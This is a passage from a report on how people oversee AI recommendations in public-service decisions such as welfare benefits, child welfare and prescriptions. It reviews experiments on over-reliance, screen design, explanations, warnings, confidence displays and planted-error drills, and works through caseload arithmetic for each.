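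De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the others. The visits that followed suggest the workers chose well, since social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

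Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest calls "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. Workers investigated 66 percent of all calls with this label, and 57 percent of those that should not have had it. They resisted the fault to some extent, but each investigation that still resulted was a serious intrusion into a family's life.

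The workers could do this because they had information that the fault had not affected. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the family history that the model had read as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it helped that the workers had learned the job before the tool arrived and had time to look things up. The researchers say that new staff who train with the score from the start might do worse.

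A missing record is easier to notice than most errors. If the model has the right facts and still predicts badly, the officer may find no sign of the error in the file. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so the study cannot show that workers are more accurate than a properly functioning model. It does show that people can limit the damage when a system breaks, a benefit that average error rates from normal operation don't measure.

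An office can estimate how many errors this protection adds. In the running caseload, the officer adds 18 errors in a normal month. If a fault raised the AI's error rate to 20 percent and her own rates stayed the same, she would remove 48. Over time she would reduce errors only if faults affected more than about 27 percent of months. An officer with good independent information would catch more errors during a fault, so she would reduce errors overall even if faults were less frequent. Regular audits might also find the fault at a lower cost, but they would not help families whose cases were decided before the audit.

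### Sending only the uncertain cases to a person

An office can have an officer review only the cases where the AI is uncertain. Suppose the AI is confident in 900 of the 1,000 cases and wrong in 20 of these, and uncertain in the other 100 and wrong in 30. If the officer reviews only those 100, and her rates of correcting and introducing errors stay the same, she corrects 12 errors and introduces about 3. That leaves 41 errors in total, compared with 50 under full automation and 68 when she reviews every case. The uncertain cases may be harder for her too, but even if she overturned 10 percent of the AI's correct recommendations in them, 45 errors would remain.

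*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for dividing cases between an AI and people. The AI must give a calibrated probability, x, that a statement is true. Following the AI is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The method compares this with V(x), the measured share of cases that people get right when they see that probability. The AI should decide the cases where following it would be right more often than people are, and people should decide the rest.

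The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the office words that probability or which other cases it automates. If so, one experiment is enough to predict how well many different arrangements would perform, without testing each one.

To try it, the researchers asked 1,501 people online to judge whether factual statements were true. Participants could search the web and saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, of the probability that each statement was true. When the estimate was 50 percent, participants judged 62 percent of statements correctly, so they improved on the AI. When it was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI. The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

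| Who decides | Do people see the AI's estimate? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI in every case | No people involved | 73.3% |
| People in every case | No | 68.9% |
| People in every case | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Yes | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases worked best, and nearly all of the benefit came from deciding who should handle which case. Showing people the estimate in the uncertain cases made no significant difference.

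Participants mostly went wrong by trusting their own judgement too much. In the first stage, 29 percent of the statements they called certainly false were true. But the radiologists who gave the AI too little weight in the earlier experiment did not overrate themselves. An office that wants to reduce bad overrides would need to know which mistake its officers make, because telling them how accurate the AI is might not help if they are overconfident.

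The researchers also estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The best policy would send 13.9 percent of the statements to people, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. Having people decide every case with the AI's help would reduce accuracy from 86.4 to 83.0 percent. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

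### Confidence can differ between groups

Unlike statements waiting for a fact-checker, people can lose income while they wait for a decision. The AI's confidence determines who gets an instant answer and who has to wait, and that confidence may be lower for minorities because the model has learned from fewer cases like theirs.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people belong to a majority and 200 to a minority, and the AI is uncertain about 60 of the majority and 40 of the minority. An officer who examines the uncertain cases then sees 7.5 percent of the majority and 20 percent of the minority. Some of the people examined may be glad that a person reads their file. Others wait longer for money or face more questions, and the officer may also be less willing to override the AI in their favour.

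False confidence is a greater danger, because nobody reviews the cases in which the AI is confident. In this example, the AI is wrong in 20 of its 900 confident cases, or 2.2 percent. If 16 of those errors fall among the 160 confident cases from the minority, the error rate for that group is 10 percent. The officer begins to reduce errors when the AI's error rate is above 9.1 percent, so she should review that group's cases even though the overall rate is below that threshold.

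An office should therefore check the AI's calibration separately for each group before it automates anything. Correcting a miscalibrated model is better than setting a different threshold for each group, because separate thresholds would make someone's ethnicity or nationality part of the decision about how to treat them. If the office cannot correct the model, it can avoid using ethnicity or nationality this way by sending more cases from every group to officers, but that would mean more work and probably more bad overrides.

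### Refusals and grants

Confidence also doesn't measure how a mistake would affect the person. An automated refusal can leave an applicant without money, while an automated grant gives her what she asked for. An office could automate only high-confidence grants and send every other case, including high-confidence refusals, to officers.

If 200 of the 900 confident cases are refusals and 5 of those are wrong, the officer corrects 2 and mistakenly grants about 8 others. The office therefore makes about 6 more errors than if it had automated the refusals. The officer's review is still worthwhile if wrongly refusing someone is more than about four times as harmful as wrongly paying someone, which is plausible when the payment is a family's main income.

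Officers may pay less attention to a file when the system is confident that it should be refused. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was most uncertain. An office that sends confident refusals to officers should give them enough time to review each one and check that they use it.

A decision in someone's favor is not always the safer outcome. On a child welfare hotline, for example, a decision to leave a family alone can put a child in danger. The office has to work out who each kind of mistake would harm before it decides which outcome to automate.

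### Loosening review in stages

With prescriptions, approving is riskier than refusing. In 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors check the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports instead that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10 percent.

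The difference matters because 250 cases spread over 192 drugs is little more than one each. Even for a single class, 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That assumes the doctors notice every error. If they caught only 40 percent, like the officer in the caseload, the limit would rise to 3 percent.

Reviewing prescriptions after they go out cannot protect a patient who has already taken the wrong drug, but it can help the state decide whether to continue. Ongoing review of a random sample can also help catch faults like Allegheny County's, which can appear long after a system has passed its first checks. For this to work, the rules need to state the error rate at which doctors would go back to checking every prescription before it goes out.

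## How the design of the interface changes reliance

After an office sends a case to an officer, it must still choose what her screen displays and in what order. In the running caseload, she accepts 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and rejects 38 of the 950 right ones. A change to the screen can affect either number, often lowering one while raising the other, and it may also take time or reduce goodwill.

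### Deciding before seeing the output

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. These techniques are called cognitive forcing because they make people think at the moment they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI recommendations. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace in three-quarters of the photographs.

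Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer. The rest had to either click a button to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
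| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people working without the AI still did best on the photographs that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the figures imply that accuracy on its correct suggestions fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent, so the participants seem to have rejected some correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones.

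The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. The evidence that people dislike being made to think is also weaker than often claimed. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, but this is only a correlation. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex and only slightly less appealing (3.6 against 3.8 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance). An officer who has to use the same design 50 times a day may be less patient with it.

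People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers, including the replacement, from 2 to 11 percent. For everyone else, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant.

Answering before seeing an AI's advice doesn't stop people from abandoning a correct answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed written cases before an AI gave its own diagnosis. When the AI gave a wrong diagnosis that differed from the doctor's, doctors switched to it 26 percent of the time if their trust in the AI was high and 8 percent of the time if it was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 percent of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own.

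### Keeping the two judgements apart

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) mainly target this kind of stubbornness. They reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including medical diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time when it was wrong.

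Berger and colleagues propose that the officer and the AI judge each case separately, with the officer never seeing the AI's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Across the ten datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

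Suppose an officer working alone would get 80 of the 1,000 cases wrong, and that her mistakes, her colleague's and the AI's are unrelated. She and the AI would disagree in about 122 cases. After her colleague settled those, about 14 errors would remain, compared with 50 for the AI alone. But people and machines tend to get the same hard cases wrong. In the datasets, the second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong. At those rates, about 50 errors would remain, no improvement on the AI alone. Trained officers may well do better, since many of the datasets involved amateurs.

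When the AI was wrong, the separate judgements were 11.9 points less accurate than those of people who had seen its advice, because the second person so often made the same mistake as the AI. The method's average gain of 4.45 points comes from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. That gain may not justify the added errors in court, where a wrong recommendation can mean a wrongful detention.

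### Evidence without a verdict

A screen can also help with a decision without proposing one. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose another airport when something went wrong in a flight simulator. Every version of the system listed the nearby airports in a table, with weather, runways and fuel. One version showed only the table, a second also recommended up to three airports, a third marked possible problems in colour throughout the flight, and a fourth gave the coloured hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

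In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the system recommended Hanover. Every other plane bound for Hamburg would be heading there too, but the system had no information about traffic. Hanover otherwise looked sensible. Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the extra traffic.

| Version (eight pilots each) | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
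|---|---|
| Table only | 1 |
| Recommendations | 6 |
| Coloured hints | 4 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 |

Only the difference between 1 and 6 is statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test. Groups of eight pilots are too small to show whether hints are safer than recommendations. The hints did influence pilots, however. The system coloured slightly wet runways red, which made several pilots less inclined to choose Berlin even though they thought its runway was fine.

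Recommendations did not save time compared with hints. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster than pilots with the table alone. In a medical emergency, those who had hints beforehand and then a recommendation were about 82 seconds faster than those who only had the recommendation, probably because they had already made a plan and the system confirmed it. (That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.)

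Thirty of the 32 pilots said the most useful thing was having all the information in one place. This is encouraging for welfare offices, where an officer might otherwise open four systems to compare a payslip with a tax record. Gathering the information requires no prediction, though an AI can still do some of the searching. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that directs pathologists to the parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without showing its estimate of how likely a tumour is. Its designers set it to flag too much, so a pathologist who found nothing in the flagged areas could be fairly confident that the rest contained no tumour.

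A summary can bias a decision even if it doesn't recommend one. When a summary of an asylum interview leaves out a threat the applicant described, the officer has no recommendation to question and no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A list that links each fact to the page it came from lets the officer check those facts, but it doesn't alert her to omissions.

### Why explanations often fail

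An officer who sees that a recommendation to stop a benefit rests on an old payroll entry can reject it. Explanations are meant to expose bad reasoning like this, but they work only if she reads them critically, which takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Language models have made this worse, since they can write a fluent case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

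An explanation should help when checking it is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. An officer needs ten seconds to compare "Payroll record of 28 February shows wages" with a letter saying that the job ended in March. To check "The claimant's account lacks credibility", the officer has to reread the whole interview and form a view, so the explanation saves no work. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and others showing that explanations can reduce over-reliance under certain conditions, but doubt that real tasks often meet them.

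*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, which involved real screening work. In it, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 proposals for a global health challenge. Some had no AI, some saw only a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in a newer version of the research, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. Evaluators who saw rationales followed the AI more often, especially when it said to reject, and turned down more proposals that an independent expert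 panel would have advanced. The panel could be wrong about which proposals deserved to succeed, but in both versions the rationales increased compliance without improving decisions more than bare recommendations did. The increase in rejections should concern a benefits office, where the equivalent of a rejected proposal is a refused claim.

Other recent experiments found less harm but little benefit. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that narrative explanations, however persuasive, did not meaningfully change people's accuracy compared with a simple prediction. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive narratives slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

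*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight factual claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Participants used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to either rate. But explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence, which they did 55 to 57 percent of the time with explanations and 83 percent of the time without them.

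Even 55 percent is high compared with earlier studies, in which people given links to outside sources clicked them only 10 to 28 percent of the time. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same page as the verdict, one click away. They also limited people to five minutes per claim to create some urgency, but an officer with sixty files waiting may have less time and so read less.

Making explanations optional also has a drawback, because people may choose not to see them. Rand (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* discusses Chan's paper. Participants acting as lending officers often chose not to know why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. They were most inclined to avoid the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment. An officer with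 a target to meet may likewise prefer not to learn that a score depends on something close to nationality.

Explanations can also cause under-reliance. Brown describes research by MIT Sloan's Kellogg and others in which people who could see how an algorithm worked were more inclined to second-guess it.

The affected person's claim to an explanation remains just as strong. She has good reason to read it closely because she wants to find any mistake in her case, whereas the officer wants to finish the file. An office can therefore owe her a full explanation and still be wise not to show the officer a long, persuasive one.

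### Arguing the other side when trust is high

Srinivasan and Thomason tried showing people reasons against the AI's answer, but only when they were likely to need them. Each participant answered 30 questions, which were science questions for laypeople and diagnoses for doctors. After every question they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was above 8, the AI's next recommendation came with a counter-explanation, one or two reasons why it might be wrong.

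When trust was high, this reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent. A forced ten-second pause after the recommendation also helped. When trust was low, a supporting explanation reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 percent, while a message that the AI was thinking did not help. Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, so their rates are not comparable with the 60 percent in the caseload.

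Counter-explanations shown on every question helped less than those shown only at certain times. When the AI was overconfident, showing them on every question left high-trust participants worse off than showing none. People may stop reading a caveat that always appears.

An office cannot easily reproduce the trigger, because officers seldom learn the right answer after each case and few would want to rate their trust 50 times a day. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's previous interactions with the AI, but their best estimates correlated only moderately with the reported ratings (about 0.5) and were poor at identifying moments of very high or low trust.

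Using the officer's trust as the trigger also raises a problem of fairness. Two claimants with identical files may get different treatment because the officer reviewed one of them after a run of good recommendations and the other after a bad one. It seems better to tie the counter-explanation to the case, for instance by showing one with every recommendation that would take away someone's income. That rule is easy to justify to a claimant, but the experiment did not test it.

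### Warnings

The easiest measure is to tell officers that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments about an invented disease. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or light cells. The AI misclassified 10 of the 60 pictures, all with the same 60/40 mix of cells.

| Experiment | What participants read beforehand | Errors where the AI was wrong |
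|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | 30% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% |
| 3 | Nothing about errors | 35% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

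The first two experiments suggest that warnings work, although in the first, the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the task. The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, and the effect almost vanished while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, people who had read the warning did not differ significantly from those who had never used the AI, whereas unwarned people still made more errors. The warning may therefore keep officers from learning to make a system's errors themselves, even if it does little to stop them accepting its advice.

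Participants' own estimates suggest why. In the third experiment, more than 80 percent of those with AI said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had been warned. On average they put the error rate at about 20 percent, close to the true rate of 17 percent. They still followed the AI in a task that people without it found easy. A general warning does not show an officer which recommendation is wrong.

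Warnings take little effort to add, and in the first experiment Vicente and Matute found no sign that warnings made people reject correct advice, so an office may as well include one. It should state the error rate rather than the accuracy, though "5 percent wrong" may sound reassuring in a way that "20 percent wrong" did not.

### Confidence displays

Unlike a general warning, a confidence figure can differ from case to case, but it is useful only if it is calibrated. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong in 20 of the 900 cases where it was confident and in 30 of the 100 where it was not. An accurate display would show "about 98 in 100 like this are right" for the first group and "about 70 in 100" for the second, so the officer would know which cases to check most closely. If the display showed 95 percent for every case, the 30 errors in the second group would look as safe as the rest.

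People respond to an AI's certainty figures even when those figures carry no information about whether it is correct. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants used the AI's verdict 63 percent of the time when it stated high certainty and 47 percent when it stated low certainty. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often in both groups.

Srinivasan and Thomason compared a calibrated AI with one that overstated its confidence. Both displayed confidence figures between 50 and 95 percent, but the calibrated AI was right 71 percent of the time and the overconfident one 64 percent. Low trust was more common with the overconfident AI, presumably because participants saw it give wrong answers with high confidence. This seemingly healthy correction depended on immediate feedback. An officer who learns of a mistake eight months later, if at all, has no such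 protection against an overconfident system.

A display can also fail when its information is accurate. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and these participants did no better than those who saw only the explanation. A calibrated confidence figure also gives officers a good reason to hurry through the 900 high-confidence cases, which still contain 20 errors.

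### When only disagreement needs a reason

Many systems let an officer accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason for an override. The reason helps anyone who may want to review the override, but requiring it makes accepting a recommendation less work than rejecting it. If each reason takes six minutes to write, an officer who correctly overrides 50 wrong recommendations spends five hours more on writing than a colleague who approves everything unread.

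A tired officer will then override only when she is very sure. In signal detection terms, the rule raises her criterion without improving her ability to spot errors (her d-prime). Suppose the criterion rises from 1.0 to 1.5, an invented shift, and her d-prime stays at 1.5. She now catches 11 wrong recommendations instead of 20, and rejects 12 right ones instead of 38. Her total errors fall from 68 to 51, so the rule is an improvement if every error counts equally.

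The number of errors does not show who bears them. If a wrongful detention is five times as harmful as a mistaken release, the result depends on whether the system recommended detention or release.

| Every recommendation is to | Harm without the rule | Harm with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | 30 × 5 + 38 = 188 | 39 × 5 + 12 = 207 |
| Release | 30 + 38 × 5 = 220 | 39 + 12 × 5 = 99 |

Officers should therefore have to give written reasons whenever they choose the harsher outcome. An officer who detains someone would have to explain why, whether the recommendation was to detain or to release. This proposal rests on arithmetic rather than an experiment, but it fits the usual legal principle that the state must give reasons to the people it harms.

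Requiring a reason for all 1,000 decisions would be even-handed but probably self-defeating, because officers would paste in a standard paragraph. They become more tempted to do this as systems improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that the more reliable an AI becomes, the more it costs to motivate people to check it.

### A screen for stopping a benefit

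In the earlier example, the system recommends stopping a man's housing benefit because of payroll data, although a letter from his employer says that he left the job in March. A screen based on the evidence above would take the officer through six steps.

1. She sees the question she has to answer, "Is he in paid work now?", and the relevant documents side by side, each with its date. There is no score and no colour. The pilots' experiment supports leaving out the recommendation at this stage, and Warren and colleagues' results support putting the documents on the page itself. Neither study involved caseworkers, and a document that the system fails to list is still easy to miss.

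2. She records a provisional answer (stop, continue, or find out more) and clicks on the document that decided it. Answering first reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment as part of a group of designs, though not clearly on its own. The third option is there because people with AI advice so rarely admit that they don't know. Whether a button would change that is untested.

3. The recommendation appears as one line, with a calibrated figure and the record behind it: "Stop. Payroll entry of 28 February. About 70 in 100 recommendations like this are right." She can check the entry against the letter in seconds. There is no narrative, given what happened in Lane and colleagues' experiment. The wording of the figure is a guess, and if the office can't show that the figure is calibrated, it should leave it out.

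4. If she is about to stop the benefit, the screen displays the best evidence against doing so, here the employer's letter, and waits ten seconds. Counter-explanations and pauses both worked at moments of high trust. Tying them to harsh outcomes instead is untested, and officers may learn to ignore them.

5. If her provisional answer was to continue and the recommendation has changed her mind, a colleague who has seen neither answer decides. This borrows the second person from Berger and colleagues, but uses one only where the AI has talked an officer into the harsher result. Nobody has tested it in that form. It will let some people keep money they are not entitled to, because an officer who wrongly continues a payment meets no such hurdle.

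6. If the benefit stops, she writes the reason in words that the man will receive. If it continues, the document she clicked on is enough. The case for this rests on the arithmetic above.

A short notice at login would give the system's current error rate. Vicente and Matute's third experiment gives little reason to expect much benefit from it, but it would take up only one line.

A decision to detain could follow the same order, with detention in place of stopping the benefit, but the time available would be different. A custody officer at night may have only minutes, which would make the ten-second pause easier to keep than the colleague's involvement.

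Even in a welfare office, two extra minutes per file add up to 33 hours over 1,000 files. The office could save some of this time by using the full sequence only for recommendations to refuse or stop a payment. The parts may also work less well together than they did separately, since each experiment changed only one or two things at a time, mostly for volunteers who used the system for less than an hour. The office can test this by giving the new screen to a randomly chosen half of its officers, leaving the rest with the old one, and comparing how many wrong recommendations each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects. The test requires cases for which the office already knows the right answer.

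## Experiments on planted errors

A planted error is a wrong recommendation that an office writes itself and places among genuine ones. Because the office knows which recommendations it planted, it can measure how often officers notice them. It may also hope that planted errors keep officers alert, so that they catch more of the system's own mistakes. In the report's example caseload, the officer would then catch more than 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations that the system produced, without rejecting many more than 38 of the 950 right ones. An officer who catches more planted errors but no more of the system's own has only become better at spotting the planted ones.

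### Four practices that are easy to confuse

A welfare office could expose its officers to wrong recommendations in four ways. It could give new officers ten practice files, two of them with a wrong recommendation, and go through the answers afterwards. It could put a wrong recommendation into an officer's queue and tell the officer about it the same day. It could buy a cheaper model that is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000 instead of 50. Or it could put a wrong recommendation into the queue, say nothing, and count how many officers accept it.

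| Practice | When officers meet the wrong outputs | Do they learn that the outputs were wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in training | In practice cases, before the real work | Yes, from the trainer or the simulation |
| Planted errors in live work | Among genuine cases | Yes, soon after each one |
| A worse system | Throughout the work | Only as they would with any error |
| Errors used to measure | Among genuine cases | Not while the test is running |

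Evidence about one practice is weak evidence about the others. The cheaper model makes 50 more real errors, which harm people whenever officers miss them. If officers were more careful with it, that would not show that planting errors in the better model has the same effect. Officers also cannot learn from a test if its errors are kept secret from them.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose an exercise that tests whether a person can recognise mistakes in AI advice. The exercise mainly measures this ability, though it could also serve as training if the person then saw the results. They argue for the exercise but do not report a trial of it.

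### Why planting might work

Planted errors might lead officers to expect more errors. If the office adds 50 planted errors to the 1,000 recommendations, 100 out of 1,050 are wrong, and the odds against a given recommendation being wrong fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1. An officer who adjusts to the new odds will reject recommendations on weaker evidence. If her ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones stays the same, she catches about 29 of the 50 genuine errors instead of 20, but rejects about 94 right recommendations instead of 38. That is an improvement only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

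Planted errors might also give officers feedback sooner. An officer who wrongly stops a benefit may hear about it months later, after an appeal, or never. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a loop that operates in the meantime, in which correct advice raises trust and trust reduces checking. While the advice stays correct, checking less has no bad consequences, so people check even less. Learning about an error at once interrupts the loop. It might also show the officer what a wrong recommendation looks like, if the planted errors resemble genuine ones.

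Finally, planted errors might make checking more rewarding. If a file takes 20 minutes to read, an officer who reads every file comes across a wrong recommendation about once every seven hours. With planted errors, she comes across one about every three and a half hours, and her manager can give her credit for each one she finds.

If planted errors work because reviewers expect them, an office could simply announce that some recommendations are false. If they work because reviewers get feedback, the office has to reveal each planted error, because any it keeps secret will have no effect.

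### Failures in training

Much of the training research comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and gave a diagnosis. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, and each click showed a reading for ten seconds. The researchers could tell from the clicks who had checked the diagnosis.

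In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some of the 24 participants encountered false diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during training, while the others were only told that the aid could fail. The first group checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. Manzey and colleagues reported that 21 percent of the participants, about five people, still followed a false diagnosis in the test. That is too few to show whether the training reduced these mistakes or only increased checking.

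Also in 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested a different failure, in which the aid did not report a fault. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. For about half of the students, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected faults. The others trained with an aid that reported every fault, and were told only that it might fail. All then worked through 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid did not report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

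| | Met silent failures in training | Only heard about them |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Missed the first unreported fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 18% | 22% |

The training made a large difference at the first unreported fault but almost none at the second. By then, the students who had only heard about failures had experienced one, which seems to have protected them about as well as the training protected the others. This is mildly encouraging for planting errors in live work, but everyone met the faults in the same order, so the second may also have been easier to notice.

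The protection did not extend to wrong diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60 percent of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74 percent of students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. The students who caught it had checked 89 percent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 percent among those who followed it.

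The reverse also seems to hold. Bahner and colleagues report from their group's earlier work that people who had seen false diagnoses in training checked no more than others did when the aid reported nothing. An office that trains officers on disability supplements the software failed to flag should therefore not expect them to get better at resisting wrong recommendations to stop a benefit. The training has to include both kinds of failure.

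A later experiment, published in 2016, tested whether protection lasts and whether it carries over from one kind of failure to another. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated control system. Depending on their group, the automation was fully reliable, sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis, or sometimes missed a fault. A week later they worked with the system for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow the automation when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors from following the automation than missed faults did. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test.

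The Berlin experiments give slightly more reason for hope about training than *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* did, because letting people experience a failure did more than telling them about it. But each experiment tested a couple of dozen people, mostly straight after training. For wrong advice, the main danger in casework, they show more checking but no clear reduction in errors.

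### One failure early in the work

Manzey and colleagues came closer to planting errors in live work. They had 88 engineering students use the spacecraft simulation with an aid that diagnosed each fault and, if the student agreed, repaired it. For half of the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

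| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The difference in the totals, about 20 percent against 5 percent, is statistically significant. All participants had been told beforehand that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it, according to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. The early failure therefore had an effect that the warning alone did not.

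Nearly all of the benefit in the table's totals comes from students who met the final error after only five correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. With 22 students in each cell, this pattern could be chance. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but the errors alone do not show that the protection lasts.

In the longer, two-hour version of the experiment, students who had met an early failure looked at 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, and this gap did not shrink noticeably over the two hours. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed high even as their trust returned. An office that surveys its officers' trust in a system could therefore misjudge how carefully they check it.

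More checking would not have prevented every mistake. Of the 11 students who followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at all the readings they needed. Four had looked at them but could not correctly recall what they had seen, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway.

The simulation also gave feedback that casework lacks. The warning light stayed red if a student ordered the wrong repair, whereas an officer who stops the wrong benefit sees the case close like any other. The researchers did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the early failure made them better at spotting errors or only more suspicious.

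### Early errors that nobody pointed out

A much larger experiment found no benefit from early errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables and marked the one figure suggested for each as correct or incorrect. The first three suggestions were all correct for a randomly chosen half of the participants and all wrong for the other half.

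Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four of which were wrong. The early errors made no meaningful difference to how many of the four wrong suggestions participants caught, or to how many correct ones they rejected. With so many participants, the study would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter.

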